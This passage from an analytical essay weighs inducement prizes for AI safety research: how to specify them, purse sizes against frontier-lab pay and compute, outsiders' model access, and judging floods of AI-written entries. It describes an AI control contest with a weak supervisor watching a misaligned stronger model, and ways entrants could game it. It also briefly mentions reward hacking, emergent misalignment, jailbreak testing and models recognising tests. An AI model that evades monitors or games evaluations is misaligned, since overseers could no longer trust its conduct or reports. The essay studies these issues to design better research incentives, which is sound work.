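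Sponsors can also award intermediate prizes for partial results and promising failures, as Delaney suggests, on condition that the team shares what it found. This comes close to the contract in Manso's model, and it would make negative results public. But judges would have to distinguish a promising failure from a poor attempt, and a prize with a fixed test is supposed to avoid that kind of judgement.

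### Winning without solving the problem

A prize with a measurable goal can still fail if the rules let entrants win without solving the problem. Delaney warns that people will exploit a large prize if its win conditions are badly written. This could easily happen with one of Delaney's own suggestions, a contest in AI control, which is the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. Entrants would build a supervisor from a weak model, and the supervisor would have to catch harmful actions by a stronger, deliberately misaligned model within a fixed computing budget.

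If a prize's rules counted only the harmful actions caught, a supervisor that flagged everything would win. The sponsor could limit false alarms, but entrants might then train the supervisor to recognise the test model's writing style. Testing on several hidden models would make that harder, but a supervisor might still pass by relying on a trait the models all share because the same team made them.

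The Inverse Scaling organisers took similar precautions. They tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind so that nobody could tailor a task to the quirks of one public model. They also paid people to answer a sample of each winning task, because a dataset with wrong answers marked as correct would almost certainly make better models look worse. Their answers matched the official ones at least 98% of the time. Even so, a reader of *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* noticed that the correct answer in one winning logic task seemed always to be "yes", which would have let a model score perfectly without using any logic.

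A panel of experts can reject an obvious trick, but entrants can also study the panel, and Delaney worries that they will learn to look good to the judges. The ELK rules openly encouraged a mild version of this by presenting the contest as a way to understand how the Center thinks. That was reasonable for a contest meant partly as training, though it may help explain why so many entries resembled the Center's own ideas.

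### Which problems can anyone specify?

Delaney thinks the answer varies by field. Chip-verification devices are among the easiest subjects for a prize, alignment theory is among the hardest, and control is somewhere in between. Some interpretability problems also suit a prize, but the field changes so fast that a prize for a particular approach could be irrelevant within a year. Delaney's example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating a model's internal activity into recognisable features, which became popular and then declined. Delaney considers policy research too subjective for prizes.

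One entry in an essay contest that Patel ran in 2026 is more optimistic, and treats specification as work that funders can pay for. The plan starts with small prizes for ideas about what to fund. Experts would then put a value on each outcome, and lawyers, economists and forecasters would work out which ones a contract could cover. The whole process might cost a few million dollars before billions went into the prizes. The entry points out that the development economists who designed the vaccine commitment also spent heavily on drafting before anyone committed money.

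One of the essay's examples is a cheap security measure that cuts the risk of model weight theft by a set percentage, as judged by independent forecasters with strong records. Their judgment stands in for a direct test, since nobody can count thefts that did not happen. But the sponsor would then be paying for a change in the forecasters' opinions, and an entrant could earn the money by persuading them. The Future Fund's essay prize had the same weakness, since it paid for changing the opinions of the fund's own staff.

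Austin, a commenter on Delaney's post, puts less weight on both specification and money. Austin has become more doubtful about essay prizes since the Future Fund's time, and thinks supporters of prizes overrate the size of the prize and underrate the work of finding entrants and giving them fast feedback. Austin contrasts the book review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which was very good at finding talented writers, with some much better-paid Open Philanthropy essay prizes, which in Austin's opinion "weren't that good". Austin would like an annual award, modelled on the Nobel Prizes, in which a trusted panel honours the best work in several areas.

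Such a blue-sky prize could reward a theory that nobody had thought to ask for. But it would steer research only through the hope of future recognition, and a panel that has to choose a winner every year will tend to pick work whose value is already clear.

Delaney and the essay writer disagree mainly about how much careful drafting can achieve. Careful drafting would probably help in the middle of Delaney's range, which includes control and parts of interpretability, because people there know what failure looks like and the difficulty is closing loopholes. More lawyers and economists won't help much with a general theory of alignment, because alignment experts don't agree on what a solution would look like.

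### If AI systems can do the specified work

A reader of the essay raised a harder objection. Many problems in technical alignment have no robust metric, and where one exists, AI systems may already be able to do the research. On this view, prizes suit only problems with robust metrics, which are the problems that need prizes least. The reader's example of such a problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. Researchers can measure how well the stronger model performs afterwards, so an AI system can try many variations and keep the best.

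The essay writer replied that AI systems do best on problems with continuous metrics, where every small improvement raises the score, and worst where the goal is explicit but nobody knows how to reach it. Inducement prizes are supposed to help with the second kind. This distinction looks weak at the end of 2026. Proving a mathematical conjecture is an explicit goal with no score for partial progress, and AI systems now prove some conjectures that had been open for decades. The writer also suggested a prize for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model has some desirable property, and AI systems have become good at that kind of work.

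Automation gives the funder a cheaper alternative to these prizes. Suppose each run by a team of AI agents costs $20,000 and has a 10% chance of solving a problem, independent of the other runs. A funder could pay for one run after another until one succeeded, at an average cost of $200,000. A $1 million prize for the same solution would cost five times as much. The prize is worth the extra money only if outsiders have ideas or models that the funder lacks, or if the funder has badly misjudged the odds.

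Writing the specification may then be the scarcer skill. Someone who turns a vague worry about deception into a test that is hard to cheat allows others to automate much of the remaining work. A good benchmark is therefore more valuable than when people had to do all the subsequent research themselves, and a contest like SafeBench is less of a compromise than it looks. The tests also have to be harder to exploit, because entrants with thousands of AI agents can search the rules for loopholes far more thoroughly than a few human teams could in 2022.

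## How large must a purse be to matter beside frontier lab pay and compute?

Even a cheat-proof test is of little use if the teams most likely to pass it have no reason to try. Many of those teams work for frontier developers, whose budgets are far larger than most prizes. The largest purse among the five AI safety contests was $250,000, which Anthropic takes in every two minutes.

### Purses measured in hours

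Anthropic is the easiest developer to use for comparison because it had to publish its accounts when it applied to sell shares in October 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16,956 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Over 92 days that is about $128,000 a minute, so a $10 million purse equals 78 minutes of revenue.

Anthropic's revenue overstates what the company could spare. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion, slightly more than the company earned. Staff and compute budgets are better yardsticks, because a contest entry would draw on both. Staff cost $1.7 billion in the quarter, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). Compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion, according to *The finances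 of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

| Purse | Anthropic's revenue | Its compute spending | Its staff costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 8 minutes | 13 minutes | 78 minutes |
| $10 million | 78 minutes | 2.2 hours | 13 hours |
| $50 million | 6.5 hours | 11 hours | 2.7 days |
| $1 billion | 5.4 days | 9.2 days | 54 days |

The compute column includes the cost of answering customers' questions, which has little to do with research. Training alone cost Anthropic about $4.1 billion in 2025, out of roughly $9.7 billion in total expenses, according to Epoch AI, which relied on reporting by The Information. At that rate, $10 million would have paid for 21 hours of training. Epoch AI also found that final training runs take only a small share of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. So a safety project would compete for chips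 mainly with other experiments.

A fixed purse also shrinks relative to lab compute spending while the contest runs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year. If that continued, $10 million would cover about half an hour of it in late 2027 and two minutes in late 2029. Growth at that pace may well stop, but Anthropic has already committed to some of the increase. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports $70 billion in computing and infrastructure commitments due within 12 months. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

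### What a researcher gives up

Kabir calculates that the average Anthropic employee costs the company $106,920 a month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. This average covers all roughly 5,300 employees, including sales and administrative staff, so it is only a rough guide to what a researcher earns. Leading researchers probably cost more. Kabir mentions one who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year.

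Much of the pay is in shares, which made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's staff costs, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting on the filing. Without shares, the average falls to about $38,000 a month. Employees who expect the shares to rise may think their jobs are worth far more than the reported figures.

If ten people win a $10 million prize and split it equally, each gets $1 million before expenses, about what an average Anthropic employee costs the company in nine months. With a 20% chance of winning, each person's expected share is $200,000, or less than two months of that cost. Anyone who could get a job at Anthropic and cared only about money would take the job.

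### One entry decision, worked twice

As in the earlier examples, entry breaks even when the purse equals the cost of the project divided by the chance of winning.

Ten Anthropic employees would cost $6.4 million for six months at the average rate. Compute is harder to estimate. If the company's whole compute bill were divided equally among its employees, these ten would account for about $38 million over six months. A small safety project would need much less, since the bill includes customer traffic and enormous training runs. If it used a tenth, or $3.8 million, the project would cost $10.2 million in total. A team with a 20% chance of winning would then need a purse of $51 million to cover that cost on average.

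For a university group of ten doctoral students and junior researchers, six months of work would cost $700,000, assuming each person costs $100,000 a year with benefits and the group spends $200,000 on compute over the six months. At the same odds, the group would break even with a purse of $3.5 million.

| Team | Cost of entry | Chance needed for a $10m purse | Break-even purse at 20% | Break-even purse at 5% |
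|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, staff only | $6.4m | 64% | $32m | $128m |
| Anthropic, with a tenth of average compute | $10.2m | Cannot break even | $51m | $204m |
| Anthropic, with half of average compute | $25.3m | Cannot break even | $126m | $506m |
| University group | $0.7m | 7% | $3.5m | $14m |

On these assumptions, a $10 million prize would not cover Anthropic's cost of entry even if the company were certain to win, but it would justify the university group's entry if the group had a one-in-fourteen chance of winning. The university group may be less likely to win because it lacks the strongest models. Even if it had a 5% chance and Anthropic had a 20% chance, any purse between $14 million and $51 million would attract the university group but not Anthropic.

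The break-even purse is only a minimum for the university. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan, so losing $10 million would hardly affect it. A university group has to find $700,000 before it can start and will probably get nothing back, so it may need a larger purse than the table suggests, or an interim award.

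Staff costs may understate what a company gives up to compete for a prize, because a company short of good researchers will also count the work they put aside. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives the average revenue per employee over the previous 12 months. At that rate, ten people bring in $33 million in six months, and a company with a 20% chance of winning would need a $165 million purse to replace that revenue on average. That figure is surely too high, because sales would not fall by $33 million if ten researchers changed projects.

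The calculation also leaves out whatever the company gains from the research itself. If a better deception detector would be worth $8 million to Anthropic whether or not it won, its expected winnings only have to cover the remaining $2.2 million of the cost, so an $11 million purse is enough at 20% odds. A fairly small prize can therefore persuade a company to take on a project it almost wanted to do already. But the sponsor can't see how close the company was to doing it anyway. If the detector were worth $10.5 million to Anthropic, the company would have built it without a prize.

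Costs are also becoming harder to predict. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If a sponsor bases a purse on this year's salaries, compute may be most of the cost of a competitive entry next year.

### The AI Grand Challenges Act

A bill before the US Congress, the Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), would have the National Science Foundation run a prize programme that covers AI safety and pays each winner at least $1 million. Awards could exceed $50 million if they met the extra requirements of an existing law on prizes. Senators introduced the bill on 9 February 2026, according to AIP's tracking page, *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026). FedScoop reports that an earlier version, introduced in 2024, failed to advance in either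 chamber.

At the $1 million minimum, the university group above would need a 70% chance of winning to break even on average, while two people who could do the work for $100,000 would need only 10%. So the minimum suits small projects, such as building a benchmark, much better than projects that need a laboratory's staff.

Safety also shares the last of the bill's 16 categories with interpretability, privacy, content provenance and other topics. The foundation would have to run at least one cancer contest, with at least $10 million for each winner, but would not have to offer a safety prize. Every challenge must be "specific, well-defined, and measurable", which would rule out most alignment theory. The bill specifies no budget. It lets the foundation accept money from companies, charities and other public bodies, but forbids it to consider their support when choosing winners.

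The comparisons of prizes with no prizes do not help in choosing between a $1 million purse and a $50 million one. They also do not support the confidence of Senator Cory Booker's office, whose summary of the bill calls prizes "proven tools to spur innovation."

### Prizes that developers did not need

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. One of them asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Live Science, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), reports that OpenAI published a solution on 8 September, after about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, or about 880,000 agent-hours in total. The prize would cover the computing only if an agent-hour cost no more than about $1.14, and at that price nothing would be left to pay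 the staff who built and ran the system.

OpenAI could not have counted on quick payment either. Clay's rules require a published solution, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so no payment could come before the autumn of 2028. The public argument has been about credit, and neither side appears to be fighting over the money. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

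The Clay prize may still have had some effect. A company that wants to show what its models can do needs a problem whose importance outsiders already accept, and the institute's list of seven is a convenient place to find one. But the problem was famous among mathematicians long before the list appeared in 2000, and the list might have had much the same influence on OpenAI without the prize money.

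The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize is a clearer test of what money can do, because developers must give something up to win it. XTX Markets, a London trading firm, announced the $10 million fund in 2023. Half of it is for the first openly shared model to reach gold-medal standard in an organiser-approved contest, on problems like those of the International Mathematical Olympiad for school pupils. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a gold-medal score on that year's olympiad problems, using models they had not released. Keeping the models private made both companies ineligible for the $5 million, so the prize was not what led them to do the work, and it was not enough to persuade either to share its model.

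Nvidia did compete for a smaller award from the same fund, although the money was trivial for a company of its size. Its team won $262,144 in 2025 and published its method. Nvidia sells the chips that other people use to run open models, so it gives up little by sharing a model and may gain customers.

ARC Prize, the contest in abstract reasoning puzzles, has similar rules. Programs must run offline on limited hardware, and winners must publish their code. In December 2024 an OpenAI model called o3 scored 87.5% on a comparable set of hidden puzzles, using a very large amount of computing power. That was above the 85% needed for the $600,000 grand prize, but o3 was ineligible because it was a closed model running on OpenAI's own machines. In the same year's contest, a small team called MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but forfeited any award by keeping its code private. A prize can therefore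 fail to persuade a team to publish its code even when the money is not trivial to that team.

### The price of publication

MindsAI had a nineteenth-century predecessor in the American inventor John Hyatt, who developed celluloid to win a prize that a billiard ball maker had offered for a substitute for ivory. According to Maurer and Scotchmer, Hyatt then realised that the material had many other uses and patented it instead. The prize gave him a reason to start, but it was too small to compete with what he could earn from the finished invention.

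In 1839 the inventors of a French photographic process agreed to reveal it at a joint meeting of the national academies of science and art, in return for pensions totalling 10,000 francs a year. The process became free for anyone to use. Maurer and Scotchmer presume that the pensions were worth at least as much as a patent, since the inventors would otherwise have refused. Observers at the time said that patent lawsuits in England stifled a better process.

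A frontier developer with a new safety method is in much the same position, whether it patents the method or keeps it secret. It will publish for a prize only if the purse exceeds the profit it expects from keeping the method to itself. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. A technique that raised this by 0.015% would add about $10 million a year. If most of that was profit, a one-off $10 million prize would be worth less to the company than a technique that gave it an advantage for several years.

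Safety methods differ widely in how much a developer profits by keeping them secret. Better training on human feedback helps sell chatbots, so its inventor has a strong reason to protect it. A way of showing that a model is secretly pursuing the wrong goal attracts few customers, so the profit from secrecy is small. The company may still prefer silence to protect its reputation, and a prize would have to be large enough to outweigh that concern too. Prizes for publication should be most effective for the methods with the least commercial value, which are also the ones developers are least likely to fund themselves.

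### Does a bigger purse bring a bigger response?

A review by Kudymowa and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the amount of prize cash and innovation, but sponsors have behaved as if the size of the purse matters. Drawing on McKinsey's survey of 219 prizes of at least $100,000, the review reports that the total cash on offer had grown exponentially since 1970. Inducement prizes accounted for 3% of the money before 1991 and 78% from 1991 to 2007.

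The main evidence comes from Victorian farm shows, where doubling the prize money was associated with 7% more entries. If modern research teams responded in the same way, raising a prize from $1 million to $1 billion, which takes about ten doublings, would only about double the number of entries, too small a gain to justify paying a thousand times as much.

They may not respond in the same way. The agricultural society's cash could never have paid for developing a machine, so slightly larger prizes should not have changed much. The entry calculation above implies a sharp threshold. Raising the purse from $1 million to $40 million leaves Anthropic's decision unchanged, but raising it to $60 million reverses it. Studies of prizes smaller than entrants' costs can't show what happens when prizes exceed those costs. Programmers on TopCoder nearly doubled their performance for a chance at $1,000,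 which also suggests that cash works when it is large compared with what the entrant has to put in.

Many individuals gain more from the job prospects that come with winning than from the purse. If winning a safety contest raised a student's chance of a job at a frontier developer by five percentage points, that would be worth about $64,000 in the first year alone at Anthropic's average staff cost, more than the top award at SafeBench. A sponsor can cheaply increase this reward by recruiting judges whom employers respect and publicising good entries that did not win. But the contest then partly serves to recruit for the developers, and independent research loses some of its best people.

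Companies may also value a prize for its help with recruitment. If a well-publicised win helps to attract one outstanding researcher, it may be worth more than most purses to a company that pays its average employee over $1 million a year. The Navier–Stokes and olympiad cases support the advice of Kudymowa and colleagues to put prestige before very large sums of cash when the aim is to attract frontier developers. That advice is less useful for a group that can't pay its staff, because it needs money to do the work before it can gain any prestige.

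### Purses in the billions

Some proposals would end the mismatch with very large purses. Delaney suggests perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, and the essay on specifying prizes entered in Patel's contest raises the possibility of spending billions once experts have written the conditions. A $1 billion purse would justify the $10.2 million project above even if the chance of winning were only about 1%. One company reportedly offered a single recruit at least that much.

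The cost of such a prize depends on what the sponsor would otherwise do with the money. $1 billion would pay for about 1,400 six-month projects by university groups like the one above, at $700,000 each. If nobody wins, the sponsor gets the money back but will not have funded those projects in the meantime. A donor who keeps the money invested and has other funds for grants loses much less than one who stops making grants to fill an escrow account.

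Skilled researchers are scarcer than money in the short run, and training more takes years. If every entry cost $10.2 million, up to 98 teams could compete for $1 billion before the average team expected a loss, and those teams would employ 980 researchers. Most of them would have to leave other work, some of it safety research on problems without a prize. Drawing them away from making models more capable would be a gain, but developers pay the most to keep those researchers.

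The same $1 billion could fund about twenty prizes of $50 million, each close to the level at which a frontier developer with a one-in-five chance of winning would take part. Separate targets would spread the effort and limit the damage if one were badly drafted. This is probably the better use of the money where engineers can state what they need, as with devices for verifying chips. It would not help alignment theory, where nobody can write twenty good targets.

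A $1 billion prize would also add little to a developer's own reasons for solving alignment. Kabir estimates that Anthropic could be worth $1.5 trillion when it sells shares, and a company that could prove its systems safe when its competitors could not would expect to gain far more than the prize. The prize might have more influence by paying the developer to publish its solution, as the pensions did for photography, provided that the rules withheld the money until competitors had everything they needed to use the solution.

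## Can outside teams compete without the strongest models?

A prize too small to interest a frontier developer can still attract a university group, but the group has to work with the models it can get. It can use most closed models only through their developers' websites and APIs, and it often can't use the newest ones at all. How much this hurts its chances depends on what the prize is for.

### Four kinds of access

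The simplest kind of access lets a team send prompts to a model and read its answers. That is enough to look for prompts that defeat a safeguard, test for prompt injection or run most benchmarks. It is a poor way to find out what a model could do if it stopped refusing, because a refusal looks the same whether the model lacks the ability or has only learned to decline. A team also can't repeat an experiment once the developer withdraws the model version it used.

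Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. Thinking Machines Lab offers a fine-tuning service called Tinker, and its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) describes several safety questions that need fine-tuning. One is whether a model's safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away. Another concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. Fine-tuning also helps researchers tell whether a model that refuses a dangerous task has the skill to do it. If a little training brings the skill back, the model probably had it all along. Outside teams can sometimes do such work on closed models. Researchers first described emergent misalignment in an OpenAI model they had fine-tuned through the company's paid service. But the developer decides which models it offers for fine-tuning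 and what training data it accepts.

To inspect a model's internals, a team needs its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With the weights, the team can record the model's internal activity while it answers, alter that activity and see what changes. Most interpretability research depends on this access, and so does any deception detector that reads a model's internal state instead of its words. Without a developer's permission, an outside team can do this work only on open-weight models.

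A team also needs enough compute to repeat its experiments. Suppose a fine-tuning run costs $2,000 on average, and a team wants to compare two training methods on four model sizes, with five runs per combination. The 40 runs would cost $80,000. Thinking Machines Lab offers credits of up to $50,000, which would pay for three runs per combination, and that may be too few to tell a real difference from luck.

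Questions about trends need the most compute. One example is whether reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the task was meant to achieve, gets worse as models improve. On several of the tasks that won the Inverse Scaling Prize, the trend later reversed in a larger model, so a team limited to smaller models would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

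*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

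Other measures mostly give a longer gap. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can finish. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in hacking skills.

*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions. One possible reason is that developers of open models have tuned them to the public tests. An outside team that chooses a model by its public scores may therefore do worse than it expects when a sponsor uses hidden problems.

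All these comparisons leave out models that developers have not released. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continued. A pause like this can shrink the measured gap, because open-weight models have to catch up only with released models. Outside teams would look closer to the frontier while the developer's own researchers worked with models that nobody else could prompt.

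A lag of three or four months is tolerable for much of safety research. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". By that standard, a team with Kimi K3.1 Pro has a model about as good as a trailing developer's public one. Researchers can start developing a new way of reading a model's internal activity on an older model. The lag matters far more when the problem is new. If models only recently became able to recognise a particular kind of test, a team can't study that ability in a model that lacks it.

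### When a frontier developer enters

Suppose an outside team can spend $1 million for a 12% chance of meeting the goal of a $10 million prize. With no serious competition, its expected winnings are $1.2 million, so it enters. Then a frontier developer with a 60% chance of meeting the goal also enters. If both succeed, the sponsor picks the winner at random.

The team now gets the money if it succeeds and the developer fails, or if both succeed and it wins the draw. Its expected winnings are $10 million × 0.12 × (0.4 + 0.6/2), or $0.84 million, which is less than its cost, so it doesn't enter. If a compute credit cuts that cost to $0.8 million, the team enters again.

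| Situation | Team's chance of being paid | Expected winnings | Cost to the team | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No developer | 12% | $1.20m | $1.00m | $0.20m |
| Developer enters | 8.4% | $0.84m | $1.00m | −$0.16m |
| Developer enters, team gets a $200,000 credit | 8.4% | $0.84m | $0.80m | $0.04m |

The team would need a credit of at least $160,000 to break even, more than three times Thinking Machines Lab's maximum. The credit would also have to replace compute that the team would otherwise have bought. If the team had planned to spend only $100,000 on compute, a larger credit would still save it only $100,000, but it could run more experiments. Those experiments might be enough for the team to break even at its original cost, if they raised its chance of success from 12% to about 14.3%.

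It is less clear that the sponsor should want the team back. The developer alone has a 60% chance of finding a solution, and adding the team raises the chance to 64.8%. If a solution is worth $10 million to society, as in the earlier example, the increase is worth $480,000, but the team's work costs $1 million whoever pays for it. A solution would have to be worth about $21 million to justify that cost.

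If the developer would keep its solution to itself, however, only the outside team's success would help everyone else, and its 12% chance of success is worth $1.2 million, more than the work costs. So compute credits make the most sense for problems whose solutions developers are unlikely to publish. They also make sense when a sponsor needs a result from somebody who doesn't sell the model, such as evidence that a popular safeguard fails.

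### Compute as in-kind funding

Governments, charities and companies already give researchers computing time. The largest American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation started as a pilot in January 2024. It combines public supercomputers with contributions from companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026).

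| Programme | Capacity | Who it serves | How it allocates compute | Share for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, United States | About 3.77 exaFLOPS | Universities, nonprofits and smaller institutions | Monthly cycle | One subject among many |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips | Mainly British researchers | Applications to a national programme | One subject among many |
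| CalCompute, California | Still at the planning stage | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Center for AI Safety cluster | 256 Nvidia A100 chips in its original form | Safety researchers | Free, by application | All |
| Thinking Machines Lab credits | Up to $50,000 per grant | Safety research on open-weight models | Applications to the company | All |

NAIRR has grown quickly. GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* counted more than 500 research projects before applications to run the permanent version closed in February 2026, and MeriTalk reported more than 800 by September. These totals cover every kind of AI research. CDO Magazine lists the safety and security of language models among the subjects of the first 35 projects, along with privacy and others, so the safety share could be small.

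*NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a blog post by the commercial grants service Granted AI, gives the capacity figure and a count of about 900 research teams and educators. If the figure refers to the low-precision arithmetic that AI models mostly use, an equal share for each would be about as fast as four Nvidia H100 chips. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of 14 H100s, and running the model would take more. Teams do not all compute at the same time, so a single allocation can be much larger for a few weeks. But NAIRR is better suited to many modest experiments than to a few large ones.

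Granted AI also calls 900 teams "a rounding error" compared with the number of researchers the foundation funds, and notes that the pilot had no dedicated operations staff and no single portal. The foundation has since tried to fix this with a $35 million award over five years to run a permanent operations centre, announced by the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC 2026). The money pays for organisation and support more than for chips. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spends $35 million on compute in about eight hours.

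CalCompute is further from being available to researchers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI assigned a consortium to design this public computing cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The Center for AI Safety's cluster is tiny compared with NAIRR, but safety researchers using it do not have to compete with astronomers or drug designers for time.

The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, offers computing time along with cash and office space in San Francisco and Berlin. Foresight's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lists typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000 and a strong preference for people who will work there in person, which excludes many who might otherwise benefit. Reviewing applications takes about three months, and in that time the best closed models may improve by as much as their current lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro. A monthly cycle like NAIRR's better suits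 the speed of the field.

A $50,000 computing credit costs a company with idle chips less than $50,000 to give. Thinking Machines Lab also gains users for Tinker and research on the kind of model it releases. The credit may be worth less than $50,000 to the recipient, who can't use it to pay salaries or buy time on another company's model. Cash is more flexible, but a small group may struggle to rent many chips at a good price. The Alignment Project, a British-led grant programme described on the UK government's *The Alignment Project* page, offered both cash and computing time in 2025. Amazon Web Services provided the computing time.

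### What compute cannot buy

However much computing time a team has, it needs the developer's consent to get the weights of a closed model, and developers give that consent to very few outsiders. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators of this kind. These evaluators may be able to investigate failures that no prize contestant could see, but a sponsor can't offer the same access to every entrant.

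A sponsor can partly solve the problem by asking for methods instead of findings. For example, teams could build deception detectors on open-weight models, and a developer could then run the best few on its own systems and report the scores. This would show whether the methods also work on a stronger model. But a team whose method failed there couldn't look inside the model to find out why.

Engineering staff are also scarce. Large experiments need people who can keep a job running across many chips, and universities can't match what frontier developers pay them. Without such people, a group can make little use of even a large compute allocation. NAIRR's new centre will offer training and support, which should help beginners more than teams attempting something unusual.

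AI agents are starting to fill some of this gap. Foresight Institute prioritizes projects that use compute to automate work "instead of large team budgets". Outside teams can rent capable coding agents even when they can't see inside them, so the shortage of engineers is probably easing faster than the shortage of access.

### Cheaper models, more attempts

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The price falls fastest at first, dropping 66% in the first quarter after a model reaches a new level of performance, so a team that can wait three months pays about a third as much for that level.

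If the $200,000 of compute in the example paid for running models at a fixed level of ability, the same work a year later would cost about $15,000. The $185,000 saving would be enough to bring the outside team back without any credit. But the developer would save money too, and if it used the savings to raise its own chance from 60% to 80%, the team's expected winnings would fall to $0.72 million, less than its reduced cost of about $0.82 million. Falling prices help outsiders reach a fixed standard, but not necessarily beat a competitor who gets the same discount.

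Falling model prices also help some kinds of research less than others. Roodman and Bye measure the cost of using finished models, and find that the price of computing power has fallen only about a sixth as fast, so teams that train models benefit less than teams that only use them. One reader objected that useful work also includes retries, checking and a person who signs off on the result, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly. That seems likely for safety research, where checking is often the hard part.

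A weaker model can still solve a problem more cheaply. Suppose, as before, that each run by a developer's agents costs $20,000 and succeeds 10% of the time, so a solution costs $200,000 on average. An outside team's open-weight model succeeds only 4% of the time, so it needs 25 runs on average. Mozilla put the best open model in September three points behind the closed leader on one index at 60% of the price, and two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 at 30% of the price. If each of the outside team's runs cost 60% as much as the developer's, a solution would cost $300,000 on average, but at 30% it would cost $150,000.

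Making more attempts with a weaker model helps only if that model has some chance of solving the problem. It may also take a small team longer, because the team may have to run a few attempts at a time while a developer can start a hundred at once. A prize for the first solution therefore favours the developer more than a prize that pays every team that meets a standard by a deadline.

### Entries that cost almost nothing

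Once agents can write a plausible entry in an hour, a contest may receive far more entries than its judges can read. If an expert spent three hours on each of SafeBench's nearly 100 entries, judging would take about 300 hours. At the same rate, 5,000 entries would take 15,000 hours, more than eight years of one person's work, so the judges would have to reject most entries after a glance. Unknown entrants with unusual ideas would probably suffer most, because hurried judges tend to rely on names they recognise.

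Bug bounties, in which organisations pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, ran into this problem early. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 had described a real vulnerability, and Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive to send in unchecked reports. AI could still help find real flaws, however. In the autumn of 2025, researchers using AI tools found dozens of genuine bugs in curl. The same year, the company XBOW's automated system reached the top of the American leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties. The people who benefited had good tools and checked what the tools produced.

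Better models reduce the number of obviously false reports, but that may not save judges much time. A maintainer can often test a reported bug by running the code, whereas an expert could need a whole day to refute a polished but mistaken argument about how advanced AI systems will behave.

A refundable deposit would discourage careless entries. Suppose a machine-written entry costs $5 to produce and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $20,000. It wins $20 on average, so sending in as many as possible is profitable. If entrants have to put down $50 and get it back only when the entry passes a basic check, nearly all such entries lose money. A serious team with an 80% chance of passing would lose $10 of its deposit on average. The sponsor could waive the deposit for students and people in poorer countries, but would then need to stop others from using the exemption.

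Automatic scoring removes most of the judges' work, but it increases the advantage of whoever can afford the most attempts. Sponsors can limit how often each team submits or, as ARC Prize does, how much compute an entry uses during the test. But they can't easily see how many versions a team tried on its own machines before submitting one.

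## What changes when frontier developers sponsor, judge or enter the contests?

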